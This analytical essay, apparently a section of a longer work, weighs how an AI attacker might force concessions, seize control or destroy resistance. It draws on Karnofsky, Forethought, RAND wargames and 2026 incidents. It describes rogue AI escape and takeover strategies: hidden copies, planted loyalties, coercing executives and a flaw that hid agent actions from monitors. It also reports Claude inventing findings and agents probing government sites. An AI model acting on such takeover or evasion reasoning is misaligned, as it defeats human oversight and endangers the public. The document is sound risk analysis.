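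In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps, so GTG-1002 was an AI-assisted attacker rather than an AI attacker. The campaign shows that AI could already do much of the work of skilled hackers in 2025, but it did not test whether copies of an AI would stay loyal to a plan of their own. Claude also exaggerated some of its findings and invented others, so the human operators had to check its results. The agents on the July board had to check one another's results, and they never discovered that the scorer they feared did not exist.

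## Arguments about the political position of an AI attacker

The July attack had no political aim, and no AI system is known to have attacked a society for a political end. The evidence on political limits therefore consists of arguments, simulated crises and people's reactions to smaller incidents. Much depends on the attacker's goal, because forcing a concession and taking over require different things.

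### Three aims

An AI system might try to force concessions, for example by threatening harm unless a company promised never to delete it. It could need to convince only one person, such as an executive whose secrets it threatened to reveal, and the public would not react as long as he kept quiet. But he could grant only what he controlled, and a large concession would need many people's agreement.

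The attacker would also have to trust its opponents to keep a deal. Suppose a government gave an AI system a protected data centre in return for an end to its attacks. Once the government had repaired its defences, it could cut off the electricity. The AI would need to keep its ability to attack as insurance, which would give the government a lasting reason to destroy it. Divisions among its opponents could help the attacker, because one faction might settle separately, or hurt it, because the next government might cancel the deal.

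Seizing control means taking over a government, an army or a company while it keeps running. As long as the attacker needs people to carry out its orders, it has to persuade them to obey. Coups often succeed because the plotters make success look inevitable, so nobody wants to be the last to resist. Soldiers and officials must also expect decent treatment if they obey. The attacker has to hold what it has taken. Divisions among its opponents help it most in the first hours, when other army units are deciding whether to intervene.

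An attacker can also disempower people by destroying their ability to resist, but this leaves it with ruins instead of the working state it would gain from a coup. It has to keep attacking until the survivors no longer have the weapons, communications and food to rebuild.

| Aim | Audience | Promise to stop | Follow-up | Divided opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force concessions | Needed, but may be one person | Needed | Enough to make more harm believable | May help or prevent a lasting deal |
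| Seize control | Needed while people must obey | Needed for people whose help it requires | Must hold what it takes | Helps most at the start |
| Destroy the ability to resist | Not needed | Not needed | Must prevent recovery | Slows recovery |

An attacker seizing control needs an audience and needs to make promises because it depends on people. If machines could do those people's work, the attacker might not need to do either.

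### Why the political limits might weaken

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

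People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate safely. They might deceive, threaten or pay human allies to rent it for them. They might also stay on a company's own servers and fake their assigned work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This deterrence would protect the attacker without winning it any public support.

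Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems have human-level skills, become very numerous, find somewhere safe from shutdown and coordinate against humanity. The last assumption is the weakest. He openly adopts it as a premise and leaves the question of motive to other essays. He also relies on it to answer the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs. He replies that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. That is right if nearly all the AIs are on the attacker's side. If many of them keep working for people, this comparison wrongly counts the defenders' AIs as part of the attacker's strength.

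The figure of 300 million copies is also based on the developer's computing power, and a thief would have much less. An escaped system that took over 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 calculations a second, could run 100,000 copies. That is as many as the staff of a very large company, but only one for every 3,000 the developer could run. Karnofsky does consider a world in which people have deliberately built few AIs, where a single escaped system could rent computers through human allies and multiply with little competition. This scenario does not require AIs everywhere to cooperate, but the system would have to grow for a long time without anyone noticing.

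*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the need for human cooperation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Established democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with robot soldiers would not have to win anyone over. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

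Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control machines able to replace soldiers and manual workers. The plot it describes also requires either that armies and governments already rely on such systems, or that a few people have far better AI than everyone else and can use it to hack those systems or secretly build a force of their own. The report says all this is well beyond the AI of 2025.

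The plotters Forethought describes are human: heads of state, military officials and AI company executives. A president can order an army to buy robots that obey him, but an AI system pursuing its own aims holds no office that would let it give such an order. It would have to plant a hidden loyalty in systems it helped design, break into systems designed by others, or impersonate someone with authority. Forethought does mention that an AI might deceive its human patron and take power for itself after the patron's coup.

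The most doubtful premise about this attacker is its large lead over everyone else. Open-weight models have not been far behind closed ones on AISI's hacking tests, which suggests that leads have been short. But if AI began to speed up its own development, as Forethought expects, a few months might be enough to get far ahead. Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that a single flaw or hidden loyalty would be less likely to give the attacker control of most of their machines.

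Another argument is that AI systems might not check one another as people ordinarily do. Someone who wants to seize power by force usually has to recruit thousands of others, some of whom will refuse or inform. A conspiracy among AI systems might involve only a handful of models, no matter how many copies were running. Within an AI company, the same models might also write the software, secure the network and train their successors. Models from different companies would form only a few factions, which can often strike a bargain. If some models accused others of plotting, people might not understand the systems well enough to judge whether the accusation was true.

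The bargain is the weakest step here, because each faction would have to prefer a share of power promised by other AIs to whatever people might offer for exposing those AIs. The July agents show that copies of one model can fail to inform on one another, but those agents had the same goal, which rival models might not. People could make exposure more likely by deciding in advance how they would check an accusation and what they would give the accuser.

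Attackers may not need to cooperate fully with each other, however. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire even though he had to fight another Spanish force partway through. But he also had many thousands of Indigenous allies who hated Aztec rule, so his case is better evidence that a small attacker can exploit a divided opponent than that the opponent's unity makes no difference.

### Why they might persist or grow

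Human armed groups usually come from a community that shares some of their grievances. People in that community may hide them, join them or at least not report them, and some groups have had a friendly state to shelter in. An AI attacker would start without either kind of support. A few people might sympathise with it, perhaps because they thought AI systems had rights, but they would be scattered. A government might shelter it as a useful weapon against a rival, but would have strong reason to stop once it understood that the attacker meant to disempower every government.

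An AI's promises may also be harder to trust. When the Provisional IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, independent witnesses watched and could compare the weapons with estimates of the group's arsenal. Nobody could be sure that an AI attacker had handed over every copy of itself, because a stored copy takes up little space and uses no electricity. Even if the AI meant to keep its word, its opponents would have to prepare for the possibility that it would not. An AI might also lack some of the reasons people have to keep a peace agreement, since members of a human group age, have families and come to want a normal life.

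Both problems would matter most to an attacker that wanted concessions. An attacker bent on destruction could ignore them but would face a different difficulty, which the American research organisation RAND examined in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change.

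They concluded that even a nuclear war using every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though either would be immensely hard. People are numerous and spread out, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000. The AI attacker would then have to find communities that had isolated themselves, after the society that kept it running had collapsed.

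According to Vermeer, an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim to cause it, control the physical systems that create the danger, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. His team thought that an AI that failed to meet any one of these conditions would not succeed.

Extinction is a much harder goal than ending organised resistance, and an attacker that wanted only to end resistance would not need to reach the last survivors. The need to operate without people would constrain more attackers. According to the RAND study, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" in a severe pandemic. Power stations need fuel and repairs, data centres need cooling, and chips eventually fail. Making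 new chips takes specialised factories with suppliers in many countries. An AI attacker that killed or scattered the people who do this work would damage the infrastructure it runs on.

Robots could remove this limit, but only if they could do nearly all of the work, including repairing one another. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that building robots that can match people at every task will require significant technical progress. Until then, an attacker that wanted to keep the infrastructure running would have to frighten, pay or deceive people into doing the work.

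An AI attacker has a reason to take control before doing anything destructive. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's study, one commenter points out that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. It could have people build whatever it needed and decide later what to do with them. This is a good answer to the claim that an attacker must finish quickly or run out of what it needs to operate. But it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control while people still ran the power stations and could turn them off.

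Shutting down the computers an AI runs on would also harm people, who depend on the same electricity and networks. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world: disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None was reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The explosion might provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet cannot be shut down from a single point. An AI spread across ordinary commercial computers would therefore have some protection even without sympathisers, because its opponents could not destroy those computers without hurting themselves.

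Defenders would also have AI, and they have far more computers than an attacker and can choose when to test their systems. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments before it resumed training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired what they found and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

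That shows AI helping a defender, but the attacker would need only one flaw that the tests had missed. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The defending agents may also be copies of the attacker or closely related models, and share its blind spots or even its aims. Using several unrelated models would reduce this risk.

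### A first attack that leaves governments working

Suppose an AI system cuts off electricity and communications in several countries for a few days. Thousands of people die, but governments, armies and most data centres keep working. Nobody yet knows who did it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran on a similar crisis, with 50 participants in all, about a third of them current or former government officials. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. At the start they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had happened around the world. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread through computer systems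 everywhere and were taking over factories.

In the first week, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, such as around Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. An AI attacker would therefore gain more from that week if its opponents blamed one another, and staying silent might be enough to make that happen.

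An attacker that wanted concessions would soon have to state its demand. It could pose as a human group, but then the government might retaliate against that group or offer the group something the AI could not use. If it revealed that it was an AI, it would end the confusion that was keeping its opponents from cooperating. The participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted to communicate with the agents and understand their motives, which suggests that officials might at least listen to a demand, though they might not believe a promise.

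An attacker seeking control or destruction would spend the days after its attack trying to survive. The attack might have cut the power to some of its copies. Companies would be checking their servers, banks would be checking their accounts, and some of its human helpers might realise whom they had been working for. Defenders would be fixing the weaknesses it had used, so it would need new ones for a second attack. Loyal copies would not panic or surrender, but they would still need computers to run on.

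To illustrate this contest, suppose the attacker has copies on 1,000 hidden sites. Each day it loses a certain share of them, then adds new ones in proportion to those that remain.

| Sites lost each day | New sites each day | Sites after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 42 |
| 10% | 5% | 183 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,270 |
| 1% | 5% | 3,197 |

If the attacker loses 10 percent a day, it has to add about 11 percent a day to stay level. The damage done by the first attack affects this calculation only by changing these two rates. A very destructive attack that made every company search its servers could leave the attacker worse off than a small one.

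The bottom row shows what happens if the first attack removes the capacity to respond. With nobody left to search for it, the attacker loses only 1 percent of its sites a day, so it more than triples in size at the same growth rate that previously left it shrinking. Backlash also no longer matters much, because people cannot act together, even if they are angrier and more united than ever.

This holds only if the sites keep running, and a power failure can shut down a site just as the police can. If the attack that scattered the defenders also wrecked the electricity supply, losses could stay at 10 percent a day or rise, and the attacker would dwindle even if nobody were pursuing it. It would need to disable the people and machines that could fight back while sparing those that kept it running. These groups overlap a good deal, since armies, emergency services and data centres use the same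 power and communications.

Such a selective attack would also have to work almost everywhere at once, because an army or country that escaped could resume the search. There is no evidence that any current system could do this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

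But defenders could also do badly in the slower contest. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, participants thought the American government was poor at shutting down dangerous machines and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. The exercises' designers chose how far the agents spread, so the exercises are little evidence of how likely such spread is. They do suggest that a government can be willing to act and still have no workable plan.

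The participants found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. Governments could begin these before they had determined who was responsible, so an attacker would gain less from confusion.

### How people reacted in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a limited test of whether AI attacks unite the people they threaten. The companies reacted first, with OpenAI stopping some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and stopping again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the second halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later attributed the halt to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration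 error to get limited internet access. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, and lawmakers were pressing for one too.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access barred. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause was long enough to repair known flaws but hardly a lasting change of course. OpenAI had said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

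Government agencies were less alarmed than the companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, said that AI agents had not reached any private information there. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, though Condon notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department found no evidence of any impact on the site.

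The incidents led others to demand restraint, but President Trump refused to slow development. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he accused those who wanted to slow down of trying to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China. Rivalry with China thus gave him a reason to resist restraint.

Yet Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one says "AI". The channel addresses the problem that divided RAND's participants. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher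 LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by stray AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline might help, but only if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports that Trump told the summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had said before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

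Disagreement inside the United States had not narrowed by late November either. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control to much more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Many people were worried, but they did not unite behind one response. This is only weak evidence that an AI attack would not cause a backlash, because the incidents lacked most of the features that have caused backlash in the past. The agents killed nobody and had no hostile aim that the public could recognise. They belonged to an American company whose products many people use, so the argument was about how to regulate the company. Attacks by humans also usually shift opinion only a little, though those of September 2001 were an exception.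 An AI attack on that scale might end the dispute over brakes within days, or it might lead governments to accuse each other.

The speed of the response is more informative. OpenAI could halt its own training without persuading any politicians, because the agents ran on computers it controlled. Copies that had spread to other companies' servers in several countries would be much harder to stop, because many owners would have to act at about the same time, and some would lose a lot by doing so. Nothing the United States and China have announced so far commits either country to making that happen.
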